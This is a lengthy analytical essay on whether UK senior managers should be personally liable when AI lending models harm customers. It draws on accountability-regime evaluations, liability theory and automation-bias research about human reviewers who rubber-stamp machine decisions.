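Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. She makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot abruptly disengaged, so the pilots, who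 were more used to monitoring the aircraft than controlling it, had to fly it themselves.

At the lender, the person most likely to be in the crumple zone is the underwriter who approves the model's refusals. A regime aimed at senior managers shifts attention from her to the people who chose the system and set her workload. At Three Mile Island, it would have directed attention to the managers who ignored the filters. Elish's argument therefore largely supports having such a regime.

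A senior manager can also end up in the crumple zone if she is formally responsible for a system that the board chose and a supplier controls. TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, is at most a partial example. An outside company built the platform and the board approved the switch, but he ran the migration and could have asked for better evidence, so he had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island.

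Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and expects crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The FCA's slow investigations have many drawbacks, but they allow time to find out who controlled what.

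### Judging the decision to deploy

Matthias asks whether anyone could have predicted a particular output, whereas the reasonable-steps test is about whether the manager was careful in deciding to use the system and in setting up controls around it. She can know that the model will wrongly refuse some applicants, even if she can't know which ones. She can then decide which cases it may handle alone, who reviews its refusals and when to switch it off. Similarly, the 97% figure is a good reason to put an emergency phone in every lift, even though it can't be used to predict when a particular lift will go wrong.

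On this view, unpredictability can be a reason for blame as well as an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for allowing a vehicle on public roads when she knew that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is the main point for a financial regulator.

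The senior manager has also accepted the role knowingly and for good pay, unlike most underwriters, so it is fair to expect more care from her and to require her to explain failures she did not personally cause. But this doesn't make her guilty of whatever happens, just as an insurer paid to bear losses isn't to blame when a customer's house burns down.

The reply still leaves some harms that are nobody's fault, because a careful manager can have bad luck. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable. They are less satisfied with the philosophers Simpson and Müller's argument comparing AI to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. But engineers and courts largely agree on what reasonable care means for bridges, while for AI this is still disputed.

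They also warn against letting experts alone decide what was reasonable. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because those opinions can favour the profession. The same caution should apply in finance, where relying mainly on AI suppliers' assurances is not reasonable just because most firms do it.

### Where the reply weakens

The reply assumes that the manager had a real choice and enough information to make it. With an opaque model from an outside supplier, she may have neither. Addleshaw Goddard points out that expert advice or detailed checks may be unrealistic when the technology is proprietary. It also notes that the Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. But she can usually still refuse to buy the model, restrict what it does or track its results. It would be harder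 to blame her if the supplier secretly changed the model after she approved it, or if every product on the market were equally opaque and the lender couldn't operate without one.

A manager who inherits a system did not decide to deploy it. Keeping it is also a decision, but she can't sensibly make it on her first day, and replacing a lending model could take a year. If the system harms people in her second week, she is hardly to blame. By the ninth month she has had time to test it and restrict it if necessary. It may be fairer to blame her predecessor if the original approval was careless. The duty of responsibility applies to whoever managed the activity when the breach occurred, but the FCA could use the conduct rules against the predecessor for the approval itself.

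Pressure from the board raises a different problem, because the manager may know what she ought to do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who understand their legal obligations but can't resist pressure from superiors to use a weapon in a certain way. A head of lending whose board has promised investors large savings from AI faces milder pressure of the same kind. Her pay seemed to justify holding her to a high standard, but it also makes it harder for her to refuse.

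The head of lending still has more freedom than a soldier. She can object in writing, insist on limits or, as a last resort, resign. If the chief executive overrules a clear objection, he or she deserves most of the blame for the deployment, and the head of lending should answer only for the controls she could still influence. If she never objected, the pressure explains her decision but excuses little of it.

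### A tool that works for 95% of customers

Addleshaw Goddard offers a hypothetical that tests the reply well. A senior manager approves an AI tool with good intentions, after it tests well and speeds up decisions in a pilot. Advisers have warned her that the technology has inherent limitations and may behave unexpectedly in some cases. The firm adopts imperfect safeguards. The average time to reach an outcome falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases, customers get the same outcome as before. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

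The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but concedes that the matter is arguable under the present regime. It advises financial firms, so its sympathy for her isn't surprising, but her case is good. She had evidence that the tool worked, sought advice and adopted safeguards. The warning she received was general and did not specify which customers would suffer or how many. Nobody could remove the limitations, so her only other option was to keep a process that made everyone wait a month. The FCA asks whether conduct was deliberate. She did deploy the tool deliberately, but every approval is deliberate in that sense, and she did not intend the failures.

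The size of the failure counts against her. If 20,000 customers a year use the service, 19,000 get the same answer about four weeks sooner and 1,000 suffer serious harm. Most people would probably wait a month to avoid a one in twenty chance of serious harm. How the harm is distributed matters too. If a tenth of the customers are self-employed and all the failures fall on them, the tool fails half of them so that everyone else can have a faster answer. Simpson and Müller would also object to this, because they require a technology to keep both the total risk and the risk to each person low.

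The pilot is the most important part of the case. If a tool fails 5% of the time and staff properly check a random 100 of its decisions, the chance that they find no failures is only about 0.6%. The manager's culpability therefore depends on why this tool tested well. She would be culpable if the pilot measured speed and nobody checked whether the outcomes were right. She would probably also be culpable if it left out the customers for whom the tool fails and she could easily have seen who was missing. She has a much better defence if the harm took months to appear or the supplier changed the tool afterwards, provided that she kept monitoring the results.

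Her response to the first reports also matters. She may have done all that anyone could fairly ask if she stopped the tool within days, but a good original decision would not help her much if she let it run for six months because the average figures were excellent. Addleshaw Goddard leaves both points open, so its hypothetical has no single right answer. On the facts given, the approval alone seems insufficient grounds for personal blame, but the FCA would have good reason to ask for the pilot's results.

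### Personal fault or strict liability for the firm

Whether or not the manager is to blame, the 5% still need a remedy. Strict liability would make the firm pay for the harm even if nobody had been careless. It solves the problem of compensation without requiring anyone to show that a particular person could have predicted the failure. It also suits cases in which twenty people each made a small error, none serious enough to justify a personal sanction.

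Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, partly through taxes and insurance. Strict liability would instead make the firm that profits from the tool pay, and the firm would pass some of that cost on through prices to the customers who enjoy the faster service. Strict liability would also test whether the tool is worth using. If each failure costs a customer £2,000 and 5% of decisions fail, failures add an average of £100 to the cost of each decision, so a firm that saves only £60 per decision would be better off without the tool.

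British financial regulation does not go this far. A firm as careful as the manager in the hypothetical might not have broken any rules, and some of the 5% might then struggle to get compensation.

Strict liability has its own weaknesses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that no-fault schemes can draw attention away from who behaved badly and how to prevent the harm. Such schemes also ignore reckless behaviour that hurts nobody, and a rich company may simply pay. Personal liability based on fault handles these problems better. It lets a regulator hold a manager accountable for deploying an untested model even if no harm results, and say publicly that a particular decision was wrong. But it compensates nobody, and it fails when fault is spread across too many people or does not exist.

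Strict liability for the manager herself would punish careful people for bad luck, and few managers could afford to compensate a thousand customers. It would be fairer to make the firm strictly liable for the harm and sanction managers personally only for carelessness. In the hypothetical, the firm would then pay the 5% without waiting years for the FCA to decide whether the manager should have examined the pilot more carefully.

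## Does personal liability change how senior managers behave?

Most senior managers and firms say that personal liability changes how managers behave. They report clearer responsibilities, more careful decisions and more documentation. But nearly all the evidence is what people in the industry say about themselves and their colleagues, and very little of it concerns AI.

### When liability deters

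In the standard economic account, a manager weighs the burden of taking care against how much it would reduce her expected sanction. The expected sanction is the chance that a regulator detects a failing, times the chance that it then makes a finding against her, times the penalty. Taking care may not reduce this to zero, because a careful manager may still face an investigation.

Suppose the lender's head of consumer lending could order an independent test before approving a new model. Without the test, the approval has a 2% chance of leading to an investigation of her. One investigation in ten ends in a sanction, which is close to the FCA's record, and a sanction would cost her £2 million in fines and lost earnings. Her expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × £2 million, or £4,000. If the test halves the chance of an investigation, it cuts that expected loss by £2,000. If it also delays the launch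 and costs her £10,000 of her bonus, fear of a sanction won't persuade her to order it.

An investigation harms a manager even if it ends without action. If years of uncertainty would cost her another £500,000 in strain and lost promotions, the test saves her a further £5,000. Cases closed without action may therefore deter carelessness too. But the FCA also investigates careful managers, and the more often it does, the less a manager gains by being careful.

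Apart from the one in ten, these figures are invented. Real managers don't know the true chances either, so they go by what they see and hear. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) summarises responses to a 2023 call for evidence. Several respondents worried that the small number of enforcement actions led some senior managers to believe that a breach would have no consequences.

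Managers may also see the two regulators differently. Senior industry insiders interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) described the PRA as more consistently engaged and criticised the FCA for understaffing, lack of expertise and rapid staff turnover. If managers generally share that view, those at a lender supervised only by the FCA may feel less pressure than those at a bank using the same model.

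The regime can also work when managers have little fear of a fine. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) calls the regime principally a supervisory tool. In letters sent after important meetings, the PRA increasingly asked firms to name the senior manager responsible for dealing with each risk. A manager named in the reply knows that a supervisor will ask her about the risk again, which is much more likely than an investigation.

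### Why paperwork can displace scrutiny

A manager who has to prove she was careful benefits most from the kinds of care that leave a record. She can read and sign a validation report in ten minutes, but if she spends an afternoon thinking about which customers the tests left out, there may be no record of it unless she finds something.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides her effort between several tasks, and her employer can measure some of them better than others. A strong reward for the tasks that are easier to measure draws effort away from the rest. In the simplest case, where there are two tasks, only one is measurable and risk doesn't matter, the best reward for an extra hour on the measurable task is P − kS, where P is the value of that hour, S is the value of an extra hour on the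 other task, and k is the number of hours taken from the other task for each hour added to the measurable one.

Suppose an hour of record-keeping is worth £100 to the lender's customers, an hour of scrutiny is worth £400, and each hour of record-keeping displaces half an hour of scrutiny (k = 0.5). The net value of another hour of record-keeping is then £100 − 0.5 × £400, or minus £100, so the regulator should discourage it. But k depends on the kind of document, and it can be negative. If writing down the reasons for an approval makes the manager notice that she has none, the records increase scrutiny, and the regulator should reward them for more than their own value.

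The model also assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without reward. A conscientious head of lending will ask questions even if no one could prove that she did, but the paperwork could leave her no time to ask them.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how this happens in organisations. Auditors can rarely check the work itself, so they check the systems that are supposed to control it, and organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. The audit then becomes a ritual that reassures everyone but may reveal little about the work. At the lender, an auditor could confirm that every model had a validation report, an owner and a signed approval, all on time, without learning that no test had included self-employed applicants.

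The closest British example is the yearly certification of staff. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that firms with many certified staff carried out thousands of individual assessments a year, which involved HR, compliance and line managers without clear added value. The account comes from firms that wanted less paperwork, but it fits Power's argument well.

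Handovers between managers are stronger evidence that documentation helps. In the PRA's survey, 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers. A departing manager who has to write down what is going wrong gives her successor information that might otherwise have been lost. Fewer firms reported improvements in compliance and ethics training (85%), culture (71%) and whistleblowing procedures (47%). One possible explanation is that firms improved most in what is easiest to evidence, but a simpler one is that the regime deals with handovers directly.

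*The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, an analysis of organisational culture, argues that firms may rely too much on tick-box measures of culture and treat compliance with the regime as proof that their culture is sound.

### What British evaluations found

The PRA's evaluation is the largest published study of the regime. In early 2020 the regulator sent a voluntary survey to 140 of the banks and insurers it supervises, and 120 replied. Among respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of the departments that run the regime inside firms said it had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour. Fewer senior managers, 83%, reported a positive change in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

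Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. This is a minor weakness, because 117 answers from a random sample of firms would put the true figure within about four percentage points of 94%. A much bigger problem is that the respondents were in effect assessing their own work, and their regulator was going to read the answers. The PRA addressed one part of the survey to the senior manager responsible for implementing the regime and the other to the department that implements it. The PRA itself advises "a degree of caution" in interpreting a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates.

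The evaluation's disciplinary figures are less favourable to the regime. Firms must notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, when there were approximately 7,850 senior management functions. Yet 94% of firms said the regime had, at least occasionally, helped them hold individuals to account. Firms may have done so informally, or better behaviour may have left little to punish, but the PRA considered the number of notifications modest.

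The evaluation also cites a survey of bank and building society employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong. By 2019 the figure was 66%. This is better evidence, because employees were judging their bosses and the regulator didn't run the survey. But the 2019 survey covered a wider group of employees, and the results can't separate the effect of the regime from other changes over the period.

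UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that the managers had become more cautious about risk, but that there was less evidence of change among other staff. This is a serious limitation for AI, because most of the people who build, test and monitor models are not senior managers.

The interviews by Hickman and Brener help explain the survey figures. Some interviewees described more conscientious decisions, greater professionalism and clearer records. Others described managers who "lawyer up", avoid risk and cover their backs. The same manager might prepare more thoroughly for a decision and also make sure that a lawyer has approved it. The interviewees disagreed about whether the low level of enforcement meant that the regime had failed. Hickman (2023) had earlier concluded in *Reforming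 Bank Culture* that the regime was suited to its purpose in principle but fell short in practice.

### Australia's BEAR

The most detailed academic study, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh's *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), examines Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime. It uses a survey and 41 interviews with accountable persons and the people who report to them, across 15 organisations. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh found that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable, which they link to more diligent, deliberate thinking about risk.

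In her slides on the research, Sheedy reasons that the new rules make executives more diligent in managing risk, and that their better behaviour then improves the risk culture of the whole firm. In *Before the horse has bolted*, an article for company directors, she reports that executives showed more care and more interest in risk management, and argues that their subordinates copy them. She considers this consistent with the idea that accountability counters overconfidence and the habit of judging risks by whichever examples come easily to mind.

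The slides describe the interviewees as executives in risk, compliance and assurance. They are well placed to notice whether the heads of business lines have started asking better questions, so their accounts are better evidence than those of the business heads themselves. But they also have an interest in the law, because it makes everyone else listen to them more.

Sheedy's early results from the same research suggest that people registered as accountable persons felt the most accountable, but that feeling more accountable was not associated with excessive stress at work. Stress was higher where executives saw a gap between their organisation's professed culture and its actual culture.

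The study can't show how much of the change personal liability caused. It had no comparison group of banks without the regime, and BEAR began while a royal commission was exposing the industry's misconduct on live television. The regime also deferred executives' bonuses, which alone could have made them more careful. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) said the regime was working "for now", a sensible qualification because attention to a new law often fades.

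### Risk-taking, pay and appointments

Econometric studies could in principle avoid the problem of self-report, but few have examined these regimes. The SM&CR's staggered start provides only a poor natural experiment for comparing banks with firms that joined later. Britain voted to leave the European Union three months after the banks joined, insurers had a similar interim regime before they joined, and the pandemic began soon after most other firms joined. Any change in risk-taking or misconduct could therefore have had several causes.

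A historical study provides a cleaner test, though of a cruder kind of liability. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws on married women's property protected part of a household's wealth from the husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by men who married after the change, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This is good evidence that bankers respond to having their own money at stake. But those bankers stood to lose it if the bank failed, however careful they had been, whereas a British senior manager is liable only if at fault. The study therefore doesn't show that a rarely used fault standard has an effect of the same size.

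The evidence on pay is inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents to the PRA for which they had cut the bonus of at least one person responsible. However, the rules on adjusting bonuses predate the SM&CR, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had strengthened their effect.

Firms have mostly still been able to fill senior jobs, despite fears that good candidates would refuse them. In the same survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any roles hard to fill. Hickman and Brener's interviewees saw little effect on recruitment and did not support reports that candidates demanded "danger money", though some thought the liability put people off non-executive posts. Neither source includes the views of people who had turned a job down.

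A few firms, however, told the PRA that they struggled to recruit a head of operations or a chief risk officer, the two people most likely to answer for an AI system's technology and its independent testing. Some also found it hard to hire from IT and digital services. They partly blamed high demand for those skills, but people from outside finance were also less familiar with the regime. If that is still true, personal liability could keep out some of the people who best understand AI systems.

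### Judging the process or the outcome

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of psychological research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves, and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgement.

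Otherwise accountability can make thinking worse. People who know what their audience wants tend to adopt its view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Both could easily happen at the lender. The head of consumer lending knows in advance that she will be accountable for approving a model, which should make her more careful. But by the third month of rising refusals she has an approval to defend, which gives her a personal reason to believe the data team if it tells her that the applicants have changed.

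Experiments have compared people held accountable for how they decide with people held accountable for results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that accountability for procedure improved people's probability judgements, while accountability for outcomes tended to harm them. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) asked students how much more to invest in a product that was losing money. Those who expected to be evaluated on their decision process were less inclined to keep investing. These findings are encouraging for the reasonable-steps standard, which also depends on how a manager acted rather than on whether things turned out well.

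De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that accountability for process worked better than accountability for outcomes in simple tasks, where each piece of information contributes to the answer independently. The advantage disappeared in tasks where the pieces interact. A lending model's failures may involve such interactions, for example if it fails only for people who are self-employed, recently moved house and were paid in dividends.

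Chang and colleagues, in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap widened over time. Those accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge.

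Forecasters can learn from finding out whether they were right, but a head of lending doesn't find out which refusals were wrong, so judging her on outcomes alone would teach her little about them. The tournament suggests that process accountability works less well when nobody checks results, which is a reason to give her figures on refusals as well as a procedure to follow. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved senior managers, careers at risk or oversight of an automated system.

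The legal standard for a senior manager concerns her process, but regulators usually start examining it because the outcome was bad. That may encourage her to hide problems or avoid finding them. *Science based regulation in financial services* (2020) concludes that rules built on blame and deterrence will have limited success in preventing major disasters, and that an open culture in which people can admit mistakes may work better under the right conditions. The argument is strongest for honest errors that staff would otherwise conceal, and weaker for a manager who never asked questions, since she knows of no mistake to admit until someone else finds the harm.

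### Does fear of liability slow useful AI?

All the evidence so far comes from risks other than AI or from laboratory tasks. In the PRA's survey, the question closest to automated systems was about its guidance on senior managers' responsibility for new risks, including algorithmic trading, and 72% of firms found such guidance helpful. This suggests that managers want to know what they are answerable for, but not that they oversee algorithms any better.

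Liability may plausibly discourage good uses of AI. A head of lending who approves a model that harms people may face an investigation, but probably nobody will ask her why she rejected a model that would have approved thousands of good borrowers whom the old process refuses. A cautious manager will therefore reject some systems that would benefit customers on balance. Keeping the old process also carries some risk, because it can break the rules too, but managers rarely have to justify a system they inherited as fully as one they introduced.

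The evaluations lend this some support. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had increased risk aversion in the industry, and some attributed this partly to unclear expectations about documentation. Respondents to HM Treasury said unclear guidance could lead firms to do more than the rules require. However, the regime followed a banking crisis and was partly intended to increase caution, and neither group was talking about AI in particular.

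The evidence specific to AI is thinner. The Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers have trouble assessing opaque tools. This could delay approvals, but the regime may be meant to cause delay when a manager doesn't understand a system. Mills received 140 submissions. Respondents asked for clearer guidance on reasonable steps and expected firms to remain cautious in high-stakes uses until they had more confidence in the systems' reliability, control and assurance. Some of this caution may come from fear of personal liability, but some may come from firms not wanting to buy products that don't work.

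These opinions come from people with a stake in the answer, including technology suppliers, which benefit from faster adoption. Mills does not report how many projects firms delayed, restricted or abandoned because of a senior manager's liability, or how those systems performed elsewhere, which would be more convincing evidence.

Adoption statistics suggest that the regime has slowed the use of AI overall only modestly, if at all, since British firms' use has grown quickly with the regime in force and is close to the level worldwide. Those figures can't rule out slower adoption of the riskiest uses. But some of the largest American financial firms also keep AI from trading on its own, even though the United States has no comparable regime, so managers evidently have other reasons to be careful with systems that can lose money quickly.

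Accountability might even speed up adoption by making customers more willing to use AI. In a survey of 5,026 British consumers for Mills, 32% said clear protection if something went wrong would make them more willing, the most common answer. A fine on a manager doesn't give customers that protection, but they may find a firm's promise to put things right more believable if a named person has to answer for it.

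The government has consulted on extending the regime to appointed representatives, which are businesses that sell financial products under another firm's authorisation. If Parliament agrees, researchers could run a better test by comparing these businesses' use of AI, before and after the change, with that of firms already under the regime. They would need to start collecting data before the law changes, and to count wrongful refusals and other harms as well as the number of AI systems in use.

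## Do people who must approve a machine's output really check it?

People who must approve a machine's output check it less often than a signed approval suggests, and when they disagree with the machine they are often wrong. Suppose an underwriter at a lender has to approve every refusal the model proposes, and the head of consumer lending, several levels above her, tells the FCA that a trained person looked at each case. If the underwriter was rubber-stamping, meaning she approved refusals without examining them in a way that could have changed the outcome, the head of consumer lending loses much of her defence, perhaps without having known there was a problem.

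The underwriter sees individual cases and can change the result, but she usually can't change her workload, the screen she works from or the model. The manager can change all of those but sees hardly any cases. The conduct rules cover the underwriter too, so the FCA could act against her for carelessness. But a regulator would probably look first at whoever designed the check, as with the warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed.

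Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 policy documents from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that nearly all assume people can oversee algorithms well, when most research suggests they can't. He also argues that the policies create false confidence and move accountability from the leaders who adopt a system to the staff who operate it.

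An accountability regime is supposed to keep the blame from falling on the underwriter, but it still will if "an underwriter approved it" is enough to show reasonable steps. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the same assumption in recent American policy on government AI.

### Where data protection law draws the line

Financial regulators have not defined how much human attention a review needs to count as real. Data protection law has gone further, because it gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them.

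The leading European judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruling that lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

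EU law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. The Court ruled that SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

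A 2023 Verfassungsblog commentary points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores. A court might rule differently for a bank whose staff regularly departed from the scores. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and its ruling does not bind British courts.

Britain has since rewritten its own rule in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means evaluating someone's characteristics automatically, as credit scoring does. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

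According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. The lender may now let its model refuse ordinary applications without human involvement, but it must tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and give them access to a person who can intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the model uses sensitive data, such as health records.

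The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, set out what it expects of a reviewer in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
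- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO wants this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because people did that long before the applicant applied. The firm should also record how the reviewer was involved.

A lender can therefore review each refusal properly, or let the model decide and provide the safeguards. The risk arises when a lender wrongly believes its underwriters are reviewing refusals properly and so never sets up the safeguards. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the guidance covers only an extremely narrow class of decisions, those with no meaningful human involvement. An applicant whose case got a brief but genuine look may have neither a careful review nor the statutory safeguards. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe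 expected the ICO to finish the guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

These duties fall on the lender, and breaching them probably doesn't trigger a senior manager's duty of responsibility. The FCA could still use the same facts as evidence of weak controls. A manager who had assured the FCA that people reviewed every refusal would be in a weak position if the ICO then found that they didn't.

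### What the ICO found in recruitment

On 31 March 2026 the ICO reported on more than 30 employers that use automated tools to recruit staff, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, concludes that in practice the tools were often making the decisions.

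In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review them all, but he reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, although he clicked the button each time. So a recruitment process can include real review only for the people it accepts. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

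Lending differs from recruitment, but an underwriter with a long queue has the same reason to concentrate on borderline cases. In a case study of lending, the German research institute HIIG calls human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. That is probably right, and concentrating on those cases is a sensible use of scarce time if the model is working properly. But it would have failed at the lender, because the faulty update put self-employed applicants among the clear refusals, which reviewers check least.

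### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. Much of the early research concerned aviation. *Automation*, a 1990s report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

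When the aid gave no prompt on six events, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and almost a quarter followed it all six times. The group with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84.

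The students followed the aid even though they underrated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Telling an underwriter that the model makes mistakes may therefore be a weak protection, since the students already knew this about their aid.

The students were beginners using a crude aid on a 1990s computer, so their results don't show that an underwriter today would follow two-thirds of a model's errors. Current systems are wrong less often in many tasks, but they can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer, which might make the error harder to notice. The finding most likely to still hold is that a tool can improve the average result while making people worse at catching the cases it gets wrong.

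### Does accountability make reviewers check?

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a similar flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part. Students accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed, or for keeping the aircraft symbol on its target, did not reduce these errors.

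An underwriter whose bosses judge her on cases per hour is accountable for speed. If the experiment is any guide, this won't make her check the model's output more carefully, however much she fears missing her target.

An earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues was less encouraging. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance with automated aids. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel responsible.

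*Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment, asked people to choose between job candidates on an AI dashboard. The researchers told one group that they were responsible for the decision and warned another that the system could make errors. On one set of detailed pages, people told they were responsible clicked 14.5 times on average, hardly more than the 12.5 clicks by people who got neither message. People warned about errors clicked 22 times and spent about half as long as the others on the summary view. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact numbers are unreliable, and clicks don't prove that anyone found a mistake.

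The warning seems to have helped here, although Skitka's students followed a bad aid despite being warned. The tasks differ too much for us to explain the contrast confidently. But none of these studies supports the idea that just telling people they're responsible will make them check, which fits the wider research on when accountability improves thinking. The senior manager's Statement of Responsibilities does not directly change the underwriter's incentives.

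### Evidence from lending and the courts

In the largest recent experiment with people from banking, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

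The study's participants followed the advice only about 55% of the time, so they weren't rubber-stamping it in the ordinary sense. But they did not filter out the discriminatory recommendations, and they tended to accept advice that matched their own preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which published an account of the study, reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. It concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. An underwriter who disagrees with a model every day might also fail to filter out its discriminatory recommendations.

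Other results from finance point in different directions:

- In a pilot on peer-to-peer lending with members of the public, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that participants followed 62% of the AI's wrong recommendations. Showing them the predicted outcome of each choice raised this to 71%. Showing which features the AI had used left it at about 62%.
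- *Managers versus Machines* (2022) cites a study by Carter and Hersh at a large bank, where most managers who saw an algorithm's insights about loans did not change their beliefs.
- Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank and compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a human adviser had the final say. The adviser did not make the advice worse, and customers were more willing to follow it.
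- The FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, published in 2025, tested whether consumers could spot errors in AI-assisted credit decisions. Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong inputs harder to spot, but helped people challenge faulty reasoning, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*.

The FCA's participants were consumers judging explanations, so the result may not apply to trained underwriters. It is still worrying for the lender, because the fault there was a wrong input. A screen that lists "income: £12,000" among fifteen other items looks thorough and may make the missing dividends harder to notice.

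Experienced managers may ignore an algorithm when it is right, and members of the public may follow it when it is wrong. The two groups had different stakes, and Carter and Hersh's managers also had their own views of their customers, while participants in the lending pilot had only the information on the screen. A new underwriter who has only ever worked with the model may be more like the pilot participants.

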